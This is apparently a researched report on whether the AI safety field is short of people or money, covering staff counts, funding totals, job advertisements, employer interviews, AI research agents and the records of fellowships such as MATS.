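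The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The ten companies with the most articles include the car parts maker Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so ETO's definition covers much more than the risks of advanced AI. Chinese authors appear on 12% of the articles, but Chinese organisations account for only about 4% of the 2025 headcount, so the headcount probably misses many people in China, whichever definition is right.

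Counting authors instead of articles gives another range. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to sort papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

| Who counts as working on AI safety | People |
|---|---|
| Full-time staff at organisations focused on safety, 2025 | About 1,100 |
| Authors of two or more papers, all on safety | 1,233 |
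| The same, plus repeat authors whose papers mix safety and ethics | 3,561 |
| Authors of at least one paper, all on safety | 9,634 |

Nearly nine in ten of the 9,634 people had written only one paper. Employers have perhaps one to four thousand people to choose from if they want someone with a record in the field, and many more if they would accept a capable newcomer. Many of the people with a record already have jobs they like.

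### Charitable money

Charitable funding has grown faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field were $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers other funders too, though many of its figures are guesses from public information.

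| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot | $16 million | $50 million |
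| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

The total for 2026 is uncertain. The bulletin calculated its figure for Longview Philanthropy by doubling the growth in the first half of the year. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the organisation's 2025 giving at over $50 million, including money for nuclear and other risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million would also cover biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The total also counts some money twice, because one funder may give through another.

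Even so, the money has clearly grown faster than the staff. Dividing each total by the estimated headcount gives about $500,000 per person in 2025 and at least $1.2 million in 2026. These figures don't measure pay, since some of the money buys computing power. Some large grants also cover several years, such as the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and charities don't pay the safety staff of governments and AI companies. But one would expect a rise this steep if people were harder to add than money.

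Coefficient Giving's recent record partly contradicts its claim that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. In the spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists, and expected to allocate around $1 billion across AI safety and biological risk together. Later in the year it still made this claim, but by then it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone, on top of over $150 million already committed to biosecurity. It had removed approval steps and was making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It approved a separate $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

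A foundation short of grantmakers can still spend more by making bigger grants and investigating them less. It may then choose worse projects and neglect small ones, which take nearly as much work to assess as large ones.

### Comparisons with spending on AI

Safety funding can fall as a share of what companies spend on building AI even if the amount of useful work for safety researchers stays the same. If the industry spent $500 billion in a year, an invented round number, charitable safety funding of $1.78 billion would be 0.36% of that. If companies doubled their spending the next year to build more data centres, and safety funding did not change, the share would fall to 0.18%.

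The two sums also cover different things. An AI company's budget includes chips, buildings and electricity, while the charitable total leaves out the companies' own safety teams and all government spending. Safety research made up 8.3% of conference papers in 2026, more than twenty times its share of the money in this example.

Comparisons of staff numbers have the same weakness. A reader of the 2025 headcount compared it with the 690,900 full-time green jobs that Britain's statistics office estimated for 2023. The compiler replied that almost any comparison was possible, from the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme to Newton, who worked out gravity by himself.

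No ratio can measure what the next dollar would achieve, so the projects that funders turn down are better evidence. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to prioritize its most important bets. If those proposals would have benefited society by more than they cost, safety is underfunded, whatever its share of AI spending. But outsiders can't judge that without seeing the proposals.

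### Money that may soon arrive

Donations following Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026 could far exceed all these sums. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

More money may come from Anthropic and its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports estimates from the technology news site TechCrunch. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds shares worth about $80 billion, employees may have pledged another $23 billion, and the company's promise to match their gifts could add $53 billion. The estimates use a share price of about $95, compared with $83 at the listing.

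Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund has a broad purpose, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, as much as the largest funder now gives.

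The money may also come slowly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, and some gifts will go into accounts from which donors recommend grants later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. The pledges are also in shares, so their value depends on the AI boom continuing.

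Coefficient cites the prospect of new donors as a reason to spend faster now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money that arrives today helps them more than the same amount in two years. This fits the earlier model of supervision, in which mentors take years to train. Spending faster is also risky, because organisations that expand in expectation of new donors will have to lay people off if those donors don't appear.

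### What employers advertise for

The 80,000 Hours job board gives some idea of which skills employers want. An analysis of the board covers 3,654 advertisements for AI safety and security posts, placed by 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Each advertisement has tags for its one to three main skills, so percentages by skill add up to more than 100.

| Tag | All posts (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Public sector (386) | Universities (229) | Non-profits (440) | Leadership (349) |
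|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 48.2% | 85.6% | 46.6% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 30% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 23.6% | – | – | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% | – | – | – | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | – | 19.7% | – | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | – | – | – | 52.4% |

A dash means the analysis gives no figure. More than half the advertisements fall into none of the four groups of employers, mostly because the organisations were too small or obscure to classify quickly. The leadership posts come from all the groups.

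Much of the demand for information security comes from the companies that build models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek placed 314 of the 683 advertisements tagged as information security. That was about half of the six companies' 645 advertisements, compared with about one in eight among other employers. Anthropic placed 253 of the 645, but its needs were similar to those of the group as a whole.

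The public-sector figures describe Britain more than governments in general, because 215 of the 386 posts were at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute sought research skills in 54.4% of its advertisements and software engineering in 33%. Other public-sector employers sought policy skills in three-quarters of theirs and software engineering in only 11.7%.

Many employers want candidates with more than one skill. Research and policy skills were requested together in 414 advertisements, and research and software engineering in 362. Almost half of the posts for policy, software or data specialists also asked for research skills, which supports the complaint that people with both technical and policy knowledge are hard to find. Communications and public engagement appeared in only 6.9% of all advertisements, but in 21% of those from non-profits. Law and finance each appeared in 1.2%.

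The leadership column doesn't justify the analysis's conclusion that the field shouldn't look to researchers for its leaders. The analysis identified leadership posts by words such as "director", "head" and "chief" in the title, so it would have missed research managers and team leads, who supervise juniors. Only 148 advertisements, 4% of the total, combined research with management. Employers may need few such people, or they may promote their own staff and fill the posts without advertising. The tags also record only the main skills, and a charity looking for a director of operations may still expect some technical knowledge.

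The numbers are even weaker evidence of a shortage. Some employers hire in closed rounds, especially for senior posts. Others advertise the same post twice, place one advertisement for several hires, or only invite expressions of interest. The data don't show whether an employer filled the post, how long that took or how many applicants could have done the work. A fast-growing organisation will advertise a lot even if it fills every vacancy within a week. The AI Security Institute started in 2023 and had around 250 staff two years later, so 215 advertisements are about what one would expect from successful hiring.

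The definition of the field varies considerably between the job advertisements and the headcount. The board carried about 1,200 advertisements a year, more than the estimated 1,100 people working in the field in 2025. The six AI companies advertised 645 posts, although they had only about 110 safety staff between them according to the headcount. The board includes jobs such as product manager for AI security at Google, which the headcount would probably leave out.

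### Pay and unfilled posts

Data on pay and on how long jobs stay vacant would test for a shortage more directly, but there is little public evidence on either. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people. This suggests that some of the new money is raising pay, but the foundation doesn't give amounts or separate new staff from existing staff. The gap Transformer found between salaries at the EU's AI Office and at companies explains why the office struggles to hire, but doesn't show whether pay for safety work is rising relative to similar work elsewhere.

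*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that technical posts in the field usually pay better than jobs running courses, fellowships and student groups, which is one reason student organisers tend to aim for research careers. Yet employers say experienced people are particularly hard to find for those lower-paid jobs. Economic theory predicts that employers would respond by raising pay. Perhaps charities are reluctant to pay organisers as much as researchers, in which case employers are causing some of these vacancies themselves.

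Evidence on vacancies is mostly anecdotal. A few organisations have reportedly searched for a leader for a long time. In others, a researcher may take over out of duty when a leader leaves. The post then looks filled, although the organisation still lacks a manager and has lost a researcher. Hardly any recent information on policy organisations' hiring needs is public. It would help to record the salary in each job advertisement and the date it was taken down, though employers remove advertisements when they give up on hiring as well as when they fill the post.

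## What employers and funders say in interviews

Job advertisements show what employers ask for, but not why posts stay empty. MATS, a research fellowship, has twice interviewed people who hire and fund AI safety researchers. The second round, in late 2025, suggests that there are plenty of applicants but too few senior people with time to supervise them.

### The two rounds of interviews

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (an online pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, began as a check on the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders. They found that this applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and that even there the ability to manage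 people often mattered more than original ideas.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. This time the questions covered policy work as well as technical research. Teichman also analysed the answers and wrote the report.

Neither study can support percentages, because MATS chose the interviewees from its own knowledge of the field and both reports blend anonymous answers into a general impression. Anonymity probably made people franker, but it means that outsiders can't tell how many people held a view or whether funders disagreed with employers. The first report left policy organisations out of its analysis for lack of data, and the second covered them with only a few interviews. Some of the change between the two rounds may come from interviewing different people.

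MATS trains researchers and raises money to do so, which gives it a reason to find that the field needs more training. Some of the findings are more believable because they go against that interest. Employers told Teichman that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work independently, and that they will need fewer junior technical staff.

Nobody has tested the 2024 report's findings against what happened next. When a reader asked how the report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought the broad direction was right. There was little to test, because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later.

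### Three types of researcher

MATS sorts researchers into three types. A Connector links theory to experiments and comes up with new research directions. An Iterator runs experiments quickly, learns from each result and usually works in a direction someone else has set. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced people often fit more than one type.

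Demand in early 2024 depended on the employer.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea and had little use for a second Connector. One interviewee complained that the field already had a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Organisations began to need Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies did.

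Many MATS applicants hoped to be Connectors, but few employers wanted to hire Connectors. MATS decided to favour Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

In late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators for immediate vacancies and increasingly wanted Amplifiers. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. Employers had not yet created these jobs, and one reader worried about what would happen to people who trained for them if the jobs never appeared.

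### Why employers reject able juniors

The main finding of the second study is that a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors leads organisations to look for people who can work mostly alone. Each senior researcher can take only a small number of juniors before the quality suffers, so an organisation may have the money for more juniors but nobody to supervise them. It therefore needs people who can choose a research question, plan the work and carry it out with little help, which usually takes years of experience.

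A bad hire does particular harm here because it takes up supervision that others need. So employers most trust people they have worked with or whom a respected colleague recommends. They give less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. A capable junior candidate without these connections is likely to be rejected, and so doesn't gain the experience that the next employer will ask for. The field can therefore have too many applicants and still be short of experienced people.

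Supervision isn't the only obstacle. Some large organisations could have taken more people, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented it. AI companies mostly choose existing engineers for jobs that involve building safety methods into products. The work requires years of software experience, and nobody can learn it outside the companies.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the rejected juniors are capable. Teichman interviewed employers and funders but not the people they had turned down, and nobody tested whether those people could do the work with supervision.

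In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they mainly lacked people who could lead work independently from the start. These organisations were small and couldn't compete with large technology companies on salary, so higher pay might have solved part of the problem. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, commented on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that organisations may need more people without having the managers to absorb them.

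Junior posts seem to be rare. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies that eight organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years. This is a small sample from a single day.

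80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on responses from 38 leaders, suggests that the barrier to entry is lower outside technical research. Several leaders said that one to three years of relevant experience and a course or fellowship in AI safety could be enough. The findings appeared in a newsletter that encouraged readers to apply for jobs, but they are still useful evidence that some employers don't require extensive experience.

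Employers suggested that fellowship mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, which would be more informative than the usual glowing reference from a professor. They also suggested that fellowships offer four-week trials. Employers could then assess four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. Both ideas should help employers find juniors who need little supervision, but neither would do much for those who need a lot.

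### Shortages outside research

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that research managers could relieve some of the pressure on senior researchers without knowing the subject as deeply as the people they manage. Employers disagree about how much research experience the job requires. One thinks a good project manager with no research experience would struggle, while another thinks such a person could learn enough in weeks. If the second is right, the shortage of supervision should be much easier to fix, because other industries have many project managers.

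In policy work, employers struggle to find people who understand both AI and government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a legislature differs from the executive, and MATS heard that people learn much of this only by working in government. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours also had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The fullest public account of policy hiring that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found dates from 2023.

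In another 2023 survey, employers often said they needed information security specialists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still favours new programmes to train them, but warns that the programmes' value depends on how AI changes security work. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, can already find and exploit software flaws.

Senior managers and operations staff may be the hardest to find. They include chief operating officers, who build an organisation's systems for hiring, pay and management, and chiefs of staff, who take on some of a chief executive's work. In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, organisations named these among the posts they most struggled to fill. The shortage matters more as organisations grow, and at least one non-profit plans to expand from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

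Two organisations that run training programmes argued in spring 2026 that generalists, who manage staff, projects and whole organisations, had become scarcer than researchers. They had spoken to about 30 senior leaders over six months. They reported that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts could attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five met the basic requirements. The two organisations were announcing a programme for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

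A rough count that summer seemed to support them. Employers had filled only 7 of 27 searches for senior operations staff in the previous six months, though they filled a few more in the next month. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months and drawn hundreds of applications.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the interviews of early 2024. Employers wanted more Amplifiers then too, but yams and colleagues reported that such people were plentiful in the wider economy and that organisations often managed to hire ones who had little background in AI safety. It is more likely that demand has grown since then, or that employers now insist on more knowledge of the field, than that good managers have become rare.

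### Whether employers search too narrowly

The person who made the summer count at first blamed a lack of suitable people, but changed their mind after talking to about 100 candidates. Many had long careers in operations, had taken several AI safety courses and were keen to move quickly. Some employers had rejected them at the first stage without explanation. Others had put them through long trials, then decided they didn't fit the culture. These candidates came forward themselves, so they aren't typical of managers in general, but a field this small doesn't need many.

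Commenters under *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly objected to its statement that almost no group outside AI safety has experience building a field. One pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state and about 4 million members. Labour, health and religious movements also employ many organisers.

Employers want people who already know the subject, partly because a team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will spend its money and time differently from an ordinary charity, and a senior manager has to make decisions on that basis. 80,000 Hours adds that people work better when they believe in an organisation's purpose, and that busy staff are reluctant to spend time training newcomers. It admits that this is circular for outsiders, who need to show good judgement about AI safety before anyone gives them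 a job in which to exercise it.

Work trials offer somewhat better evidence than either side's impressions. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in them, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. That should worry employers who choose people by their CVs, but it also means a list of experienced applicants doesn't prove that employers are missing good ones. Employers would learn more by hiring some managers from outside the field and comparing their work with insiders' work after a year.

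For now, the case for hiring from outside the field seems fairly strong for posts in finance, personnel and project management. If an outsider can learn enough in a few weeks, training one wastes less time than leaving the post empty for four months.

### Grantmakers

The shortage of grantmakers is the part of the original claim most directly connected to unspent money. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide and expressed low confidence in it. The estimate would be 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

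Hazell's experience inside Coefficient Giving is better evidence. The foundation regularly delayed or rejected proposals that seemed good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them properly. Favaloro, who made technical grants there under the foundation's former name, agreed that difficulty hiring had limited its grantmaking. But when staff looked for projects they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent ones were ready for funding.

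The foundation's staff have given confusing accounts of who they need. Scott Alexander recalled Hazell saying that grantmakers should have at least six years' experience. Hazell, whose first proper job in AI safety was at Coefficient, replied that juniors with the right abilities can do the work. He agreed with Muehlhauser that people who can manage them are scarcer.

One governance grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said another reason to hire juniors is that senior people in AI safety usually have other important work to do, and experienced people from outside the field don't always turn out well.

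Even so, funders have grown quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Both grew several times faster than the field as a whole. The supply of grantmakers isn't fixed, although the funds available to distribute are growing fast too.

### What AI may do to junior research jobs

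Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed within three years. They increasingly let AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, write entire software features. Senior engineers benefited more than juniors because they noticed and corrected poor designs, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers therefore expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people who can choose good problems, judge results and direct AI systems.

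Evidence from 2026 largely supports the prediction about the work itself. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its research division was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). As recently as June, agents had put in less time than people. The agents still rarely did high-level planning, however, and a day of their effort may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's.

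The agents also need supervision. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs required at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). A senior researcher who spends an hour correcting an agent will often get something useful sooner than one who spends it teaching a junior.

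Anthropic tested AI agents on a safety research problem, how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Agents running on Claude then raised this to 97% in another five days, according to Anthropic. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person, and cost about $18,000.

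Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their case was favourable because the agents could send each attempt to a server that scored it. The Decoder also reports that the gains did not carry over to Anthropic's production models. In August, Anthropic described further work, again with a score to improve, in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception.

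So agents can already do much of an Iterator's work when a problem has a clear measure of success. People still have to decide which problems matter and whether a high score means anything. The failure on production models shows why the second question is important. Wen and colleagues also write that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, so agents might work through the backlog for some time before they replace many people.

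None of this shows that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of AI. The June snapshot of vacancies has no earlier count to compare it with, and OpenAI's figures don't separate junior from senior staff. The lack of supervisors alone could explain the scarcity of junior posts.

### Training that takes years

If employers do replace juniors with agents, they will spend less time on supervision now but have fewer people who can supervise later. In the mentor model, every new mentor starts as a junior. No single employer has much reason to train people who may soon leave for another, especially if an agent does the same work for less money. Funders who want experienced researchers in 2030 may have to pay for junior posts that employers wouldn't otherwise create.

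Longer courses may finish too late. The employers' forecast of two to five years runs from late 2027 to late 2030, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Someone who starts a six-month fellowship in early 2027 will finish before late 2027, but a doctoral student who starts that autumn will still be studying in March 2028.

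A doctorate spent mostly on learning to run experiments therefore seems a poor choice compared with one that teaches a student to choose questions and judge evidence, since employers expect to need those skills more. Those skills also take a long time to learn. yams and colleagues found that experts usually need weeks of conversation to recognise a good Connector, and that Connectors develop through wide reading and repeated argument with other researchers. A short course is unlikely to replace that reading and argument.

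Employers' current preferences are a poor guide to which students a funder should support for five years. MATS chose to favour Iterators in 2024, and less than two years later employers expected AI to take over much of what Iterators do. A doctoral student who had followed the same advice would still have been years from graduating. The student could still do well, because experienced Iterators often succeed in jobs designed for Connectors, but would need enough time and good enough supervision to learn more than how to run the next experiment.

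## What the records of safety fellowships show

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical AI safety work. They give beginners a piece of research and an experienced person who can vouch for it, both of which employers told MATS they look for. Organisers report that 75 to 90% of their alumni now work in the field, but they publish much less about how many would have entered it without a fellowship.

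### How MATS chooses and trains fellows

MATS began in late 2021 and has supported more than 630 researchers. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, who come from AI companies, government institutes, charities and universities. Each mentor or small group of mentors leads a "stream" with its own research agenda, and applicants compete for places in particular streams.

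MATS took applications until 6 September for the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027. The form takes a few hours and includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two more tests, and the coding test takes three to five hours. Those who do well apply to the streams they like and rank them. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set a trial task, and rank the people they would accept. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings and makes offers by mid-November.

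The figures below, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, are for the summer 2026 cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or trial task | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

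A language model did the first screening and scored the applications at the next stage, where most people dropped out. Other programmes seem more cautious. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that people who run fellowships usually don't trust AI to read CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches.

Fellowships that select carefully still find it hard to predict who will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings mentors later gave fellows, and found that the applications explained 8 to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had no relation to the ratings. This is partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. If a test has already removed the weakest candidates, the remaining scores may be too similar to predict much. MATS still concluded that it should give the test less weight.

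Fellows spend the first weeks agreeing on a project with their mentor. They write a research plan, carry out the project and present a poster at a symposium. A research manager meets them regularly, helps when a project stalls and gives career advice, which saves some of the mentor's time.

MATS reports that about three-quarters of its fellows go on from the 12-week programme to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. To get one, a fellow needs the mentor's support and a good result in a blind review of their research plan and poster. Most fellows therefore spend nine months or more in the programme, which partly answers employers' complaint that three months is too short to show whether someone can work independently.

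Finding a job can take longer still. MATS followed up the 36 people in its extension after the early 2024 cohort, and by December 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had found no job. Only about two people (6%) worked at technical safety organisations. The group was small and had finished recently, but the figures show that people counted as "working on AI safety" may be living on a grant rather than holding a job.

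### Length, pay and output

The other well-known fellowships differ from MATS in who pays, how much they pay and what fellows have to produce. The Anthropic terms below are for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026. OpenAI (2026) is running its fellowship for the first time, from September 2026 to February 2027. LASR Labs, a London programme, will hold its next round from January to April 2027. The MATS figures are for early 2027. A dash means the organiser's announcement gives no figure.

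| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, plus an optional 6 to 12 months | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | 13 weeks |
| Stipend | $19,200, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | – | £15,000, plus food and flights |
| Computing budget | $24,000, or up to $48,000 for technical work | About $15,000 a month | – | – |
| Expected output | A research plan and a poster | Public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset | A paper by a team of three or four |

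Anthropic pays by far the most. Its London fellows get £2,310 a week, about twice what LASR pays. MATS pays $1,600 a week, but it also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which is worth a great deal.

An Anthropic fellow costs roughly $125,000, made up of $65,450 in stipend (17 weeks at $3,850) and $60,000 in computing (four months at $15,000 a month). This leaves out benefits, office space and the mentor's time. A mentor who earns $1 million a year and spends a tenth of the four months on one fellow would add about $33,000. A MATS fellow costs $43,200 to $67,200 in stipend and computing for the first 12 weeks, before housing, meals, travel and staff. An extension raises the cost considerably.

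Anthropic planned a pilot of 10 to 15 fellows in early 2025 and now reports more than 200 fellows since then. On the 2026 terms, that many fellows would cost about $25 million. More than 65% of the fellows have published work from their fellowship. At the start of 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% had produced papers, but recent fellows have had less time to publish, and not all finished papers are published.

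LASR focuses the most on papers. Its fellows spend a week comparing possible projects and then work on one in a team with an experienced supervisor, who can train three or four people at once this way. Three LASR papers appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. MATS fellows mostly have their own projects. They have co-authored more than 215 papers, about one for every three fellows, which is close to the rate LASR aims for.

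OpenAI's fellows get mentors and credits for using the company's models but no access to its internal systems. That rules out some of the most useful safety research, such as testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents, but it also makes the fellows' work easier for other researchers to repeat.

### Low acceptance rates and empty places

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish a research fellowship in 2026. That is more than the estimated 1,300 to 1,500 people already working in the field full-time. The review estimates that another few hundred a year finish one of 15 to 20 policy fellowships.

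MATS accepts 5.7% of applicants, while many other programmes accept fewer than 3%. A three-month fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants for its ten places, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

Acceptance rates make the field look harder to get into than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. If 5,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, which have 1,500 places in total, the fellowships accept 3% of the 50,000 applications, but 30% of the people get a place. Many also try again. In summer 2026, 569 MATS applicants, about 26%, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

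Even so, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that some policy programmes can't find enough applicants who meet the basic requirements. Another likely reason is that each place is usually tied to a particular mentor, so a strong applicant in interpretability can't take an empty place under a mentor who works on chip export rules. Organisers may also prefer an empty place to a weak fellow, who would take up a mentor's time and make employers trust the programme less.

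By contrast, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows for its winter 2024–25 cohort, when it expected to take only 80. This suggests that a lack of supervisors does not always limit training. However, MATS did not think all the mentors were equally good, and taking on a fellow is easier for a mentor than hiring an assistant, since MATS pays the stipend and a research manager does part of the supervision. Someone willing to mentor three fellows for 12 weeks may not have time to manage three employees for years.

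Programmes with empty places could take some of the people that others turn away. In summer 2026, MATS waitlisted 63 people whom at least one stream had been willing to rank. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that fellowships share a database of such applicants, or invite them straight to interview. Rejection emails could at least list similar programmes that are still open. Some organisers already recommend rejected applicants to each other, and many application forms ask for permission to share data. Redirecting applicants in these ways would cost almost nothing, so it seems worth trying before anyone pays for more places.

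### What happens to alumni

The best-known figures on outcomes come from MATS, which reported in autumn 2025 that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded organisations in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. MATS now reports that 75% of everyone who graduated before 2026 is working in the field. If the share for the earlier alumni is still 80%, the share for the 2025 graduates must be below 75%. The 2025 graduates have had less time to find jobs, and junior posts are scarce.

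LASR reports 90% for its own alumni, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a comparison of several programmes that found about 80%. According to the review, the true average for all the longer fellowships is probably not much higher than 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

The size of the field is another reason to doubt that the success rate at MATS applies to all the newer programmes. If 80% of the people who finish a fellowship in 2026 took full-time safety jobs, the field would gain at least 1,600 people and more than double, but it has been growing by 21 to 40% a year. Some fellows will go on to a doctorate or a second fellowship, and the headcount misses many people at companies and universities, but the gap between the two growth rates is large.

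None of these figures measures a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. The two hypothetical programmes below each train 100 people at a cost of $125,000 per person.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it selects | People already set on AI safety | Able engineers new to the subject |
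| Fellows in the field two years later | 80 | 40 |
| Those who would have entered anyway | 70 | 5 |
| Additional people | 10 | 35 |
| Cost per additional person | $1.25 million | About $357,000 |

Programme A has twice the success rate but less than a third of the effect. Selecting for motivation makes such a difference more likely, because the most determined applicants are the ones who would find another way into the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* likewise argues that when programmes admit less committed people, those fellows are more likely to leave the field, but a fellowship can change their careers more.

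Programme A may still be the better one. If it gets the other 70 people into the field a year sooner, that adds 70 years of research, as much as its ten additional people would do in seven years. It may also make all 80 better researchers, and if one of them founds an organisation that employs 50 people, the numbers in the table hardly matter. But if employers have a fixed number of junior posts, fellows who get them may displace other applicants, in which case the programme adds fewer than ten people to the field.

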